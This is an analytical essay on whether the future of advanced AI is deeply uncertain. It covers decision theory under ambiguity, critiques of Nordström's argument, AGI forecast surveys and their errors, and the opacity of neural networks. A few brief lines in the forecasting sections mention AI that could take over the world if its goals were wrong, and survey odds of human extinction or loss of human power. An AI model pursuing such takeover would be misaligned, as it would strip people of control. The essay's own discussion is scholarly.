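# Deep Uncertainty About the Future of Advanced AI: Its Sources, How to Decide Under It, and Its Ethics

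## What deep uncertainty is, and the argument that AI is a case of it

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model linking actions to outcomes, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. The term comes from policy analysis, where planners apply it to problems such as climate change, water supply and large infrastructure. The textbook way to decide is to list the possible outcomes, assign each a probability and a value, and choose the option with the best average result. Under deep uncertainty, decision-makers lack the inputs this method needs. Many writers hold that the course of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is deeply uncertain. Others reply that this claim is exaggerated, or that the idea of deep uncertainty is itself confused.

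### Capability, use and effects

Most of what is now called AI is learned software. Engineers choose the data and write a training procedure, which adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the program does well on its examples by some chosen measure. Nobody writes the rules the finished program follows. Some learned systems, called narrow AI, have a single task, such as flagging suspicious X-rays. Large language models, trained on vast amounts of text, accept almost any request a user can put into words.

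A forecast about such systems can concern their capability, their use, or their effects. Capability is what a system can do, such as translating a contract as accurately as a professional translator. Use is how many people and firms rely on it, and for what, such as law firms sending out its translations without a second reader. Effects are the consequences for society, from jobs and prices to accidents. In the translation example, they include what happens to translators' incomes, or to a client whose contract has a mistranslated clause. The AI trajectory is the path of all three over time.

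Advances in a technology are easier to foresee than its social effects. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, a philosophical paper on public policy, rejects the blanket claim that technology is unpredictable. Combustion engines and computer hardware improved in small steps, and funding a particular technology tends to bring the expected advance. She finds social effects much harder to predict, and cites the telephone and the Internet, whose impact people failed to foresee. So someone can be fairly confident about what AI will be able to do next year and still be very unsure about its effects. Much of the disagreement over whether AI is predictable probably comes from people trying to predict different things.

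### From risk to deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured. A roulette player, for example, does not know where the ball will land, but knows every place it could land and the odds of each. Knight kept the word "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can measure the odds. According to Ellsberg's summary in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Knight held that numerical probabilities do not apply where the decision-maker is ignorant of the relevant frequencies, where calculation in advance is impossible, where the event is in some sense unique, or where the decision is important and comes only once. A government deciding how to prepare for machines that can do most office work is plausibly in all four positions.

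Knight's line concerns probabilities alone. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term planning for the RAND Corporation, drew a wider one. On their definition uncertainty is deep where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of the following:

1. the conceptual models that describe how the forces shaping the long-term future relate to each other;
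2. the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in those models;
3. how to value the alternative outcomes.

Disagreement about the model, the odds or the value of the outcomes is enough on its own to make uncertainty deep. Two economists may disagree about the model, such as whether software that speeds up AI research will make progress self-reinforcing. Two who share that model may give very different odds that the feedback starts within ten years. Two who agree on both may still disagree about whether the end of a skilled profession is a good result if services become cheaper for everyone else. In *Managing deep uncertainty*, Kwakkel traces deep uncertainty to intrinsic limits on prediction in complex systems, to stakeholders who see the problem differently, and to the way such systems keep changing while people study them.

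In this definition, "cannot agree" has to mean that informed parties still disagree after exchanging evidence. If any disagreement counted, the definition would cover almost every decision, because someone disagrees with almost everything.

Warren Walker, a policy analyst, and colleagues grade uncertainty on four levels between complete certainty and total ignorance, neither of which is ever reached. At level 1 the future is clear enough that a planner need only check how small changes in the inputs would alter the result, as with the daily post. At level 2 probabilities are available, as when a shopper picks a supermarket queue. At level 3 there are a handful of plausible futures without probabilities, and the sensible response is a precaution such as leaving an umbrella in the car. Level 4 is deep uncertainty, which has a milder form, 4a, in which analysts can still put bounds around a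 great many plausible futures, and a severe form, 4b, in which they know only that they do not know. (A longer version of the scale has five levels and counts the top two as deep.) A hospital that has measured the error rate of a fixed X-ray classifier on patients like its own is at level 2. A ministry planning schools for children who will start work in 2045 is at level 4, though informed people would disagree about whether it is at 4a or 4b.

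Writers in other fields use other names for much the same thing. In *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on the subject, Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022) prefer "severe" uncertainty and list "fundamental", "radical", "great" and "genuine" as alternatives. They also extend Lempert and colleagues' definition to include doubts about ethics and about which theory of rational choice is correct.

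### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg devised a set of choices in which Knight's distinction affects what people do. Many economists had doubted that it did. In the best-known version, as EconPort describes it, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, in a proportion the player isn't told. The player chooses between bets A and B, and then between bets C and D, on the color of one ball drawn at random.

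| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer A to B, and D to C. Each preference looks sensible on its own, since A wins on exactly 30 balls and D on exactly 60, while B might win on none and C on as few as 30. But no single set of probabilities fits both. Write *r*, *b* and *y* for the probabilities that a player gives to red, black and yellow, and suppose the player simply wants the better chance of $100:

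- preferring A to B means *r* > *b*;
- preferring D to C means *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and therefore *b* > *r*.

The two choices contradict each other. Since *r* is 1/3, choosing A implies that *b* is less than 1/3, while choosing D implies that it is more. A general dislike of gambling can't explain the pattern, since every bet pays either $100 or nothing. The players have violated what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle, which holds that a payoff common to two options should never change the choice between them. C and D are just A and B with a $100 prize for yellow added to each.

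Ellsberg's own evidence was informal. In a related problem, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 in an unknown mixture. He reported that a majority of the people he asked preferred the known urn whichever colour carried the prize, while a small minority preferred the unknown one and the rest were indifferent. He called the conditions "absolutely nonexperimental", though he added that an almost identical experiment by the economist John Chipman strongly supported the finding. It mattered to Ellsberg that the behaviour was deliberate and orderly. Reasonable people kept to their choices on reflection, and a rule can describe those choices. In the original problem, the probability of black lies between 0 and 2/3, and a player who judges each bet by its worst case within that range will always pick A and D.

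The future of AI is more uncertain than the urn. The player knows the colours, the prizes and the number of balls, and lacks only one probability. With AI, nobody can be sure of having listed all the possible outcomes.

### Six types of uncertainty

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has a name for doubt about the list itself: possibilistic uncertainty. It belongs to a taxonomy from which Nordström takes six types. (Hansson's published version, according to Andreoletti and colleagues, has eight.)

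| Type | What is uncertain | An example from AI | What would reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | States of the world | How many agencies in a country already use software to score benefit claims | More data |
| Possibilistic | What has been, is or will be possible | Whether such software can come to rely on a pattern that nobody meant it to use | Data in part, never fully |
| Interactional | What other agents will do | Which products private developers will release before a new rule takes force | Agreements with those agents |
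| Value | One's own values | How much accuracy to give up for decisions that a claimant can understand | Neither data nor definitions, as a rule |
| Structural | The scope, options, timing and owner of the decision | Whether to regulate "AI" or face recognition in public places, and which body should do it | Agreed definitions, to some degree |
| Linguistic | The meaning of words | Whether "AI" includes ordinary statistics | Agreed definitions |

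Only factual uncertainty can be reduced simply by collecting more data. Nordström warns that officials who assume all their uncertainty is factual will wait until they know more, and that the delay may do society great harm without improving the decision. The possibilistic row needs a qualification that she does not make, which is that evidence can settle part of the question of what is possible. A single demonstration proves that something can happen, but no number of observations can show that the list of possibilities is complete.

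Some uncertainty also cannot be reduced by research, because it comes from a choice that someone has not yet made. In *Uncertainty and Control*, Hansson separates uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from uncertainty that exists because an agent has not yet used its power to decide. Much of the uncertainty about AI mixes the two. For example, a regulator has to guess at a company's release plans, which the company's own board can decide.

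### Nordström's argument that AI policy is a case

Nordström prefers the term "great" uncertainty and treats "deep" uncertainty as closely related. Unlike Lempert and colleagues, she emphasizes gaps in how the problem is stated, such as missing options or unidentified consequences, and her definition does not depend on disagreement. She limits her claim to public policy on narrow AI in the public sector. The argument, set out as premises, is as follows.

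1. AI has no generally accepted definition. Officials therefore do not know what a policy covers or which options belong on their list, and this produces structural and linguistic uncertainty.
2. Nobody can foresee all the consequences of putting even a narrow AI system to work, and this produces possibilistic uncertainty.
3. AI changes faster than the rules made for it (the pacing problem), and private firms do most of the developing. Officials therefore depend on the unknown choices of others, and this produces interactional uncertainty.
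4. A decision that combines several such uncertainties is a decision under great uncertainty.
5. Better definitions and agreements might remove the linguistic and interactional kinds and perhaps some of the structural kind, but the possibilistic kind would remain.

Governments therefore decide AI policy under great uncertainty, and waiting for information will not turn their problem into what Knight called risk, where the probabilities are known.

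The premise about definitions adds little support to the argument. John Danaher, a legal scholar whom Nordström cites, observes that "energy" and "medicine" are vague terms too, and that states regulate both. A legislature can specify what a given law means by AI. Nordström grants much of this but argues that the harm arises because people who reach for an AI solution tend to skip defining the problem. This no doubt happens, but it is a procedural fault that a careful ministry could correct, and it hardly shows that the uncertainty is deep.

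Nordström's argument depends almost entirely on the premise about outcomes. She supports it partly with a remark by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues that nobody can know for sure that an application is safe without testing it in all possible contexts. This is not enough, because nobody tests a medicine in all possible contexts either, yet a trial on a good sample yields a rate of side effects, which is Knight's risk. The premise needs evidence that consequences fall outside the testers' list. Her better support is the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg's observation that chains of events no one had thought of often determine the effects of a new technology. She also mentions Amazon, which gave up a recruitment system because it could not stop the software from favouring men. That failure looks ordinary in hindsight, and anyone who buys a hiring tool now knows to check for it.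 Particular surprises therefore do move from the possibilistic list to the factual one. Her claim has to be that new ones keep arriving, and the evidence for that is mostly historical analogy. As she points out, software that explains its own decisions would not remove the uncertainty, because an explanation after the event does not help anyone foresee it.

The pacing premise conflates officials' dependence on private developers with the speed of development. Officials would depend on developers' choices even if development were slow. Speed leaves them less time to learn, and Nordström herself notes that governments faced the same shortage of time in the covid-19 pandemic, when they had to make rules quickly and revise them constantly.

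If the argument applied to every technology, we would learn nothing about AI from it. Nordström responds that the development of batteries is likely to bring less policy-relevant uncertainty than agricultural biotechnology. By her premises, batteries fairly clearly fail the test for great uncertainty about capability. People agree on what a battery is, and progress shows up on a few familiar scales, such as price and energy stored per kilogram, in increments that a regulator can follow. A better battery mostly does the old job for longer or for less money. The case is less clear for effects. Light, cheap cells helped make smartphones and small drones practical, and probably few of the people who planned for better batteries in 1990 expected either.

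Whether uncertainty is deep seems, then, to depend more on the decision than on the technology. Setting a fire-safety standard for home batteries involves something close to Knight's risk. So does a hospital's decision to let a fixed AI classifier sort the queue of X-rays that its doctors will read anyway. Leighton Andrews, a scholar of public administration, has argued along these lines that selection errors, manipulation and propaganda by algorithm are not intractable problems, since regulators are already working on them. Nordström rightly answers that such concrete issues leave out AI's broad implications for society. But she thereby concedes that some AI decisions are not deeply uncertain, and her thesis about AI policy in general is too broad because it includes them.

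The argument may be too modest for more general systems. She wrote in 2021 with narrow systems in mind. A general-purpose language model is sold without a fixed list of tasks, and its makers learn partly from their customers what it is good for. The premise about unforeseen outcomes fits such a model much better than it fits a chess program.

### The Bayesian objection

A more radical criticism rejects the concept altogether. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, hold that a rational agent can always assign a probability. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by the bets a person will accept, so that someone who gives an event a probability of 1/3 is willing to bet on it at 2 to 1. Savage then proved that anyone whose choices obey a short list of plausible axioms acts as if they assigned every event a probability and chose the option with the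 highest expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by those probabilities. In Ellsberg's summary of the Bayesian position, all uncertainties reduce to risks for such a person. Kenneth Arrow had already complained that Knight's uncertainties have "surprisingly many of the properties of ordinary probabilities".

The objection matters in practice. A government that spends nothing on preparing for a serious AI accident has in effect accepted a bet, and refusing to state the odds makes that bet harder to criticise. Bayesians therefore see the usual choices in Ellsberg's problem as mistakes. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa thought that people who make them might need more practice with the axioms. This view is common among people who worry about AI. Much of the discussion of AI risk takes place on the forum LessWrong, and a post there, *The Savage theorem and the Ellsberg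 paradox*, reports that almost everyone on the forum sides with Savage.

The usual reply is that a person can always produce a number, but it may have no basis. In a passage that Andreoletti and colleagues quote, John Maynard Keynes contrasted roulette with the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead, and wrote of the last two that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". The urn shows how one probability can be better supported than another of the same size. A Bayesian player who treats every mixture of black and yellow as equally likely will give black a probability of 1/3, the same as red. If someone then draws five balls, replacing each one, and all are black, the player's probability for black rises to about 0.58. The probability for red stays at 1/3 because the number of red balls is known. The figure 1/3 does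 not show this difference, which matters to a decision-maker who could get more information or postpone the irreversible part of a choice. A Bayesian can answer that the full distribution over mixtures records the difference. That is true for an urn with 61 possible mixtures, but the corresponding distribution for AI's effects on society would itself be a guess.

Possibilistic uncertainty is a bigger problem for the objection, because Savage's theorem starts from a complete list of states of the world. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) find this problem under different names in several fields. Decision theory calls it the "small worlds problem", economics uses "unforeseen contingencies" and "unawareness", and philosophy uses "state space uncertainty". A Bayesian may add a catch-all state called "something else" and give it a probability of, say, 10 per cent. But expected utility also requires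 a value for each outcome, and nobody can assign a value to an outcome they cannot describe.

The theorem also applies only to a single person. Even if every minister, engineer and voter had a coherent probability for every AI outcome, Savage's axioms would not make those probabilities agree, and disagreement among the parties is half of the definition that Lempert and colleagues gave. The Bayesian objection doesn't address that half. It does establish that people who act under deep uncertainty are taking positions on the odds, and that they do better to say so. If they state numbers, others can check their forecasts against events, even where the numbers began as little more than hunches. Decision theorists have also worked out rules for choosing with a range of probabilities, or with none, so people can still make reasoned choices without a single number.

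### Four reasons for thinking the AI trajectory deeply uncertain

People who think AI is a case of deep uncertainty usually argue from facts about the technology more than from definitions. Each of the four facts they cite most often could be true of a problem that ordinary probabilities can handle.

- Learned systems are opaque, in that even their makers cannot read off from the internal numbers why a system behaves as it does or how it will behave in new conditions.
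- Development is fast, so that findings about one generation of systems may be out of date before researchers have confirmed them or legislators have acted on them.
- The systems combine more information than any person can survey, which makes their conclusions hard to check and their errors hard to anticipate.
- AI keeps entering new professions, and experience from one of them may be a poor guide to what it will do in the next.

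## What the record of AI forecasts shows

If the future of AI is deeply uncertain, forecasts whose dates have passed should include some large errors, some of them made by confident people. Informed people should also still disagree about what comes next, even after comparing their evidence. Researchers have been predicting the arrival of intelligent machines for about as long as the field has existed, so there are many forecasts to check.

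### Early predictions

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when AI would reach human level. They found the experts' forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the RAND Corporation (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Forecasters also tended to place the event 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were writing.

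This poor record is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because most early predictions were informal and had vague targets, nobody tracked their accuracy, and the dataset was small. At least one early forecast with a precise target did well. In the first edition of their AI textbook, in 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, treat this as an exception and suggest that most other attempts may have failed because their targets were much less specific. "Human-level AI" has no standard measure comparable to a chess rating.

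### How far apart current forecasts are

Most current forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forecasters define AGI so differently that a predicted date means little without the definition used.

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a nonprofit research group that has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences in four rounds since 2016. It asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, which *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to "Think feasibility, not adoption." The year by which their combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching that point was 2061 in the first round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and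 2042 in December 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. AI Impacts published the December 2024 results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on that round, gives 1,580 usable answers and a response rate of 10 per cent. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less.

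In eight years, the researchers' expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, whereas the old forecasters kept predicting that the event was about the same number of years away. A sceptic could point out, though, that the last two answers, 24 and 18 years, both fall inside the old range.

The Forecasting Research Institute puts monthly questions to a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, and to superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records on other subjects. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the institute's latest AGI figures. Metaculus, a public website, pools the predictions of large numbers of people. The AI Futures Project is a small group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revises the group's forecasts.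 The philosopher Toby Ord collects several personal forecasts and adds his own in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*.

| Forecaster | What has to happen, and on what condition | Date (50% chance unless stated) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts surveys | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continues undisrupted | 2047 (2023 round), 2042 (2024 round) | Sarma and colleagues; Portfolio |
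| AI Impacts surveys | "Full automation of labour": machines could take over every occupation | 2116 (2023 round), 2098 (2024 round) | Sarma and colleagues; Portfolio |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that a commercial system beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour; given that this happens before 2100 | 2050 (superforecasters 2047) | Forecasting Research Institute |
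| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria, a lower bar than many common definitions | About 2033 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | Forethought |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | Forethought |
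| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | Forethought |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | "Automated coder": the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding; given that progress is as fast as technically feasible | 60% by January 2030 | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |

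These forecasts are conditional, and removing the conditions makes the dates later. The expert panel's forecast for AGI is 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, assuming the panel comes to agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that condition an 80 per cent chance. A person with exactly the median views would therefore reach an unconditional 50 per cent when the conditional probability reached 62.5 per cent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which happens in about 2057 if the probability rises in a straight line between the two dates. The AI Futures Project's dates leave out any slowdown by governments, so they would also have to be later as unconditional predictions.

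On Metaculus, the forecast date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Forecasting sites have to settle each question by concrete, checkable criteria, which are easier to meet than broader ideas of AGI. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the dates on such sites earlier than those from surveys with more expansive definitions.

### Definitions, wording and remaining disagreement

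Some of the spread in the table comes from forecasting different milestones, not from disagreement. An automated coder has to write software, while high-level machine intelligence has to do everything, including physical work such as plumbing. Two people who agreed about every fact would therefore give different dates if each were asked about a different milestone.

People disagree about whether AGI already exists partly because they define it differently. Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent of them thought AGI already existed, while 3.9 per cent thought it impossible. The poll is small, but its definition explains much of the disagreement. It requires a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, and respondents had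 to decide for themselves how wide the range should be. Specialists also mix up definitions. At one point Sarma and colleagues wrongly attribute to AI Impacts' survey a much easier standard, most human professions at the level of a typical human, which comes from Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), based on a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013.

The wording of a question also affects forecasts. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to take over every occupation. Yet in the 2024 round, AI Impacts' respondents predicted that machines would be able to do every task 56 years before they could take over every occupation. The gap was 69 years in 2023 and more than a century in 2022. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the question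 was about when occupations *could* be automated. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that many respondents had no settled probability and partly made one up in response to the question. Sarma and colleagues also report that a change of framing can move the date by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

Those who run the surveys can also misread a question's wording. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after a reader explained that it had misinterpreted the framing of one question, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched its expert panel.

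Forecasters can still disagree considerably when they answer the same precise question. In a pilot survey, they estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives median estimates of 20 per cent for specialists in AI forecasting and 8 per cent for superforecasters. According to METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), the survey had only 8 specialists and 10 superforecasters, so the exact ratio between the medians means little.

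The institute's larger panel gave similar results. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), experts estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The median was 60 per cent, but a quarter of the experts said 81 per cent or more and another quarter said 30 per cent or less. Across all the questions, roughly half of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts.

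Sarma and colleagues trace such differences to three disputes: whether scaling up current systems will lead to AGI, how fast AI could speed up its own development, and how quickly the economy would absorb the results. They are disputes about the model in Lempert and colleagues' sense, and people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, take opposite sides. Views also differ by affiliation. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. The company researchers may know more about unreleased systems or may have absorbed their employers' optimism, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

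### Forecasts that have come due

Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. It reports that the superforecasters gave AI systems a 2.3 per cent chance of achieving gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the domain experts gave them 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems achieved it in July 2025. One surprise proves little, since events with a 2 per cent probability do sometimes happen.

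The institute's panel had a similar experience in 2026. Between 20 April and 11 May it forecast the longest software task, in human working time, that an AI system would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours, and experts expected 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Millennium Prize question may also be settled early. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent AI results a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the prize problems. If mathematicians accept the proof and judge that it answers the prize question, the experts' forecast of 30 per cent will look badly wrong fourteen years before the deadline.

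*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. Its forecasters estimate that events have moved at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the pace it described, depending on which measures they include and how they combine them. Its predictions about society were less accurate than those about the technology. The largest error concerned how much the public would care about AI, and the scenario also expected China to have merged its AI projects by now and the leading American company to have better security. The forecasters graded their own work and left out some older predictions, but few others publish forecasts detailed enough to grade. The larger errors about society fit Nordström's view that the social effects of a technology are harder to foresee than its advance.

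So far, AI has advanced faster than the cautious panels forecast but more slowly than the boldest scenario. Moving the panels' capability forecasts earlier would have made them more accurate since 2022, but the same adjustment would have worsened the early predictions that expected AI too soon. Nobody knows how long panels will keep predicting progress too late.

### The validation problem

Success with short-range forecasts helps judge long-range ones only if the same skill produces both. Sarma and colleagues, who disclose that language models drafted most of their text under human direction and checking, give several reasons to doubt that it does. AGI would happen only once and, by their definition, has not happened yet, so no forecast of it has resolved. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Someone can be well calibrated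 about next year's test scores but badly calibrated about vague events decades away. AI researchers know the subject but have no special training in forecasting, while superforecasters have the opposite strengths, and there is no evidence about whose view deserves more weight.

The field also has few independent models. A single team or person usually builds each influential one, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or test other assumptions. The AI Futures Project's simplest model shows how much can depend on one input. "Uplift" is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The model assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, so the wait for an automated coder is

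months = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)],

where *u* is today's uplift, *U* the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, and *d* the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's estimates are *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5. They give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which from August 2026 means the spring of 2028. He treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound for today's uplift. With that value and the others unchanged, the wait is about 44 months, and the date moves to the spring of 2030. So two years of the answer depend on a quantity that someone could in principle measure today, before anyone argues about the future.

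Kokotajlo is struck that three methods, based on uplift, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete, gave him basically the same date. Readers should be less reassured by this than he is, because he guessed the parameters for all three, and the update concedes that its authors may have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views. Halstead thought his own model's output was too confident, so he lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 per cent to 60. That was probably wise, but it means the published number partly reflects a hunch about how far to trust the model.

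### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast about AI can change what happens in AI, an effect called reflexivity. The best-documented case of reflexivity is Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip was growing along a regular curve. The semiconductor industry planned around the curve, and firms invested to keep up with it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that didn't keep pace would fall behind its competitors.

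AI forecasts can affect whether they come true. Predictions of early AGI attract money and talent, which may bring it closer. The firms that invest most are often those that make the boldest predictions, so heavy spending is not fully independent evidence that the predictions are right. A forecast can also turn out wrong because people believed it, as when a warning of fast progress persuades governments to slow development. Anyone scoring that forecast later will have trouble telling this from an ordinary mistake.

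Reflexivity can reduce uncertainty as well as add to it. Moore's law made progress in chips more predictable because thousands of firms were aiming at the same target. Spending on AI hardware may be becoming more predictable in a similar way, as companies announce plans and suppliers build for them. No comparable target exists for how AI will affect wages or elections.

### From disagreement to deep uncertainty

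Uncertainty is deep only if informed parties still disagree after exchanging evidence, and the 2022 tournament came close to testing this directly. Its superforecasters and experts spent months trying to persuade each other in structured debate, and they still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI. Forecasters disagree about outcomes as well as dates, and nobody has a track record that would settle who is right. When AI Impacts asked researchers in December 2024 about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, 26 per cent gave it at least a 25 per cent chance, while nearly half gave it less than 10 per cent.

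Some of the disagreement among forecasters may come from bad reasoning. The 56-year gap between answers to two nearly equivalent questions, for example, hardly reflects anything in the world. Better questions and more practice might bring forecasters closer together, and there are hints of this in the pilot survey. When superforecasters supposed that AI systems already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, their estimate rose from 8 per cent to 18, close to the specialists' original 20. Part of the dispute therefore seems to be about a milestone that people will be able to observe, although the specialists' estimate might also rise on the same supposition. Where bad reasoning is the cause, the uncertainty is less deep than it looks. But a minister who suspects that half the experts are biased still needs to know which half, and can't tell from the record of forecasts.

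Ord instead thinks lasting disagreement is a reason for each person to hold a broad distribution over dates, because a narrow one implies that equally capable people see much less clearly than oneself. His own 80 per cent interval runs from 3 years to 100. Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of early dates, gives an interval from 2027 to some time after 2050, so he and Erdil agree that 2030 and 2045 are both plausible. Ord suggests that mixing the distributions of a few such experts would be a reasonable approach. This Bayesian answer turns disagreement into a single, very wide distribution. Its weakness is that the result depends on the weight each expert gets. Equal weighting has no track record, and moving weight from Erdil to Kokotajlo would greatly change the chance of AGI within five years. The overlap between the experts' views is still evidence against the most extreme claim,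 that nobody knows anything. On Walker's scale, uncertainty about dates looks like the milder form of level 4, in which analysts can put bounds around many plausible futures.

Some signals are also much better than others. Sarma and colleagues rate six of them for robustness, meaning how consistent and independent each signal is. The ratings don't measure the accuracy of any date drawn from a signal.

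| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trends in computing power for training | High | Necessary for capability, but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecast dates moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and participants may be biased |
| Continued gains from larger systems | Medium | Assumes that present methods and tests stay relevant |
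| Specific AGI dates | Low | No track record, and great sensitivity to inputs |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | No agreement between disciplines, and unclear speed of uptake |

The rating for dates moving earlier seems too high, because forecasts from surveys, websites and models all shift in response to the same product releases. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

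The rating for computing power is easier to defend, at least over a few years. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. But they also cite an estimate of 6 for algorithms, which would double the yearly total and, over ten years, make a roughly thousandfold difference (2¹⁰). They add that nobody can say with much confidence how computing power will translate into capability, and that with growth like this a median prediction may be of little use to decision-makers.

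Whether the forecasts are good enough therefore depends on who uses them. An electricity company deciding how many data centres to connect by 2029 can use the trends in spending and computing power much as it uses other industrial forecasts. A finance ministry working out whether workers now aged 25 will pay income tax until 2065 has to choose among forecast dates from 2030 to 2098, with no tested way of weighting them.

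## The opacity of learned systems

The link between computing power and capability is uncertain, and a common explanation is that learned systems are opaque. If so, some of the disagreement among forecasters has a technical cause that better surveys won't remove.

### What makes a process opaque

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term epistemic opacity in his work on computer simulations. He defined a system as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", but he did not explain that phrase. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), which adopts his definition, proposes that an element is relevant if someone who knew it could cite it to explain another element or the system's output. Because opacity is defined relative to a person, a spreadsheet may be opaque to the manager who reads the totals but clear to the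 accountant who built it.

Humphreys also described a stronger condition, essential opacity. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes his definition, that a person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. His standard example is large simulations, which have more steps than a person can follow. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) applies the stronger condition to neural networks, the kind of learned system behind language models. The weaker condition is more useful here, because what researchers know about networks changes from year to year, and nobody has shown where that knowledge must stop growing.

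Neural networks are opaque in a way that most simulations are not. The programmers of a climate model can identify the variable that stands for sea temperature, even if they cannot follow the billions of steps that change it. In a neural network, nobody assigned meanings to the parts. People know little about how a network forms its representation of the world during training or what the parts of that representation stand for. Humphreys called this "representational" opacity.

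### Explaining an output and foreseeing one

Complaints about "black boxes" often confuse the problem of explaining an output after the fact with the problem of predicting behaviour in advance. Solving one need not solve the other, as Nordström's remark about software that explains its own decisions implies. Geologists can explain an earthquake down to the fault that slipped without having been able to predict when it would happen. Doctors could predict aspirin's effect on a fever about seventy years before anyone knew how the drug worked.

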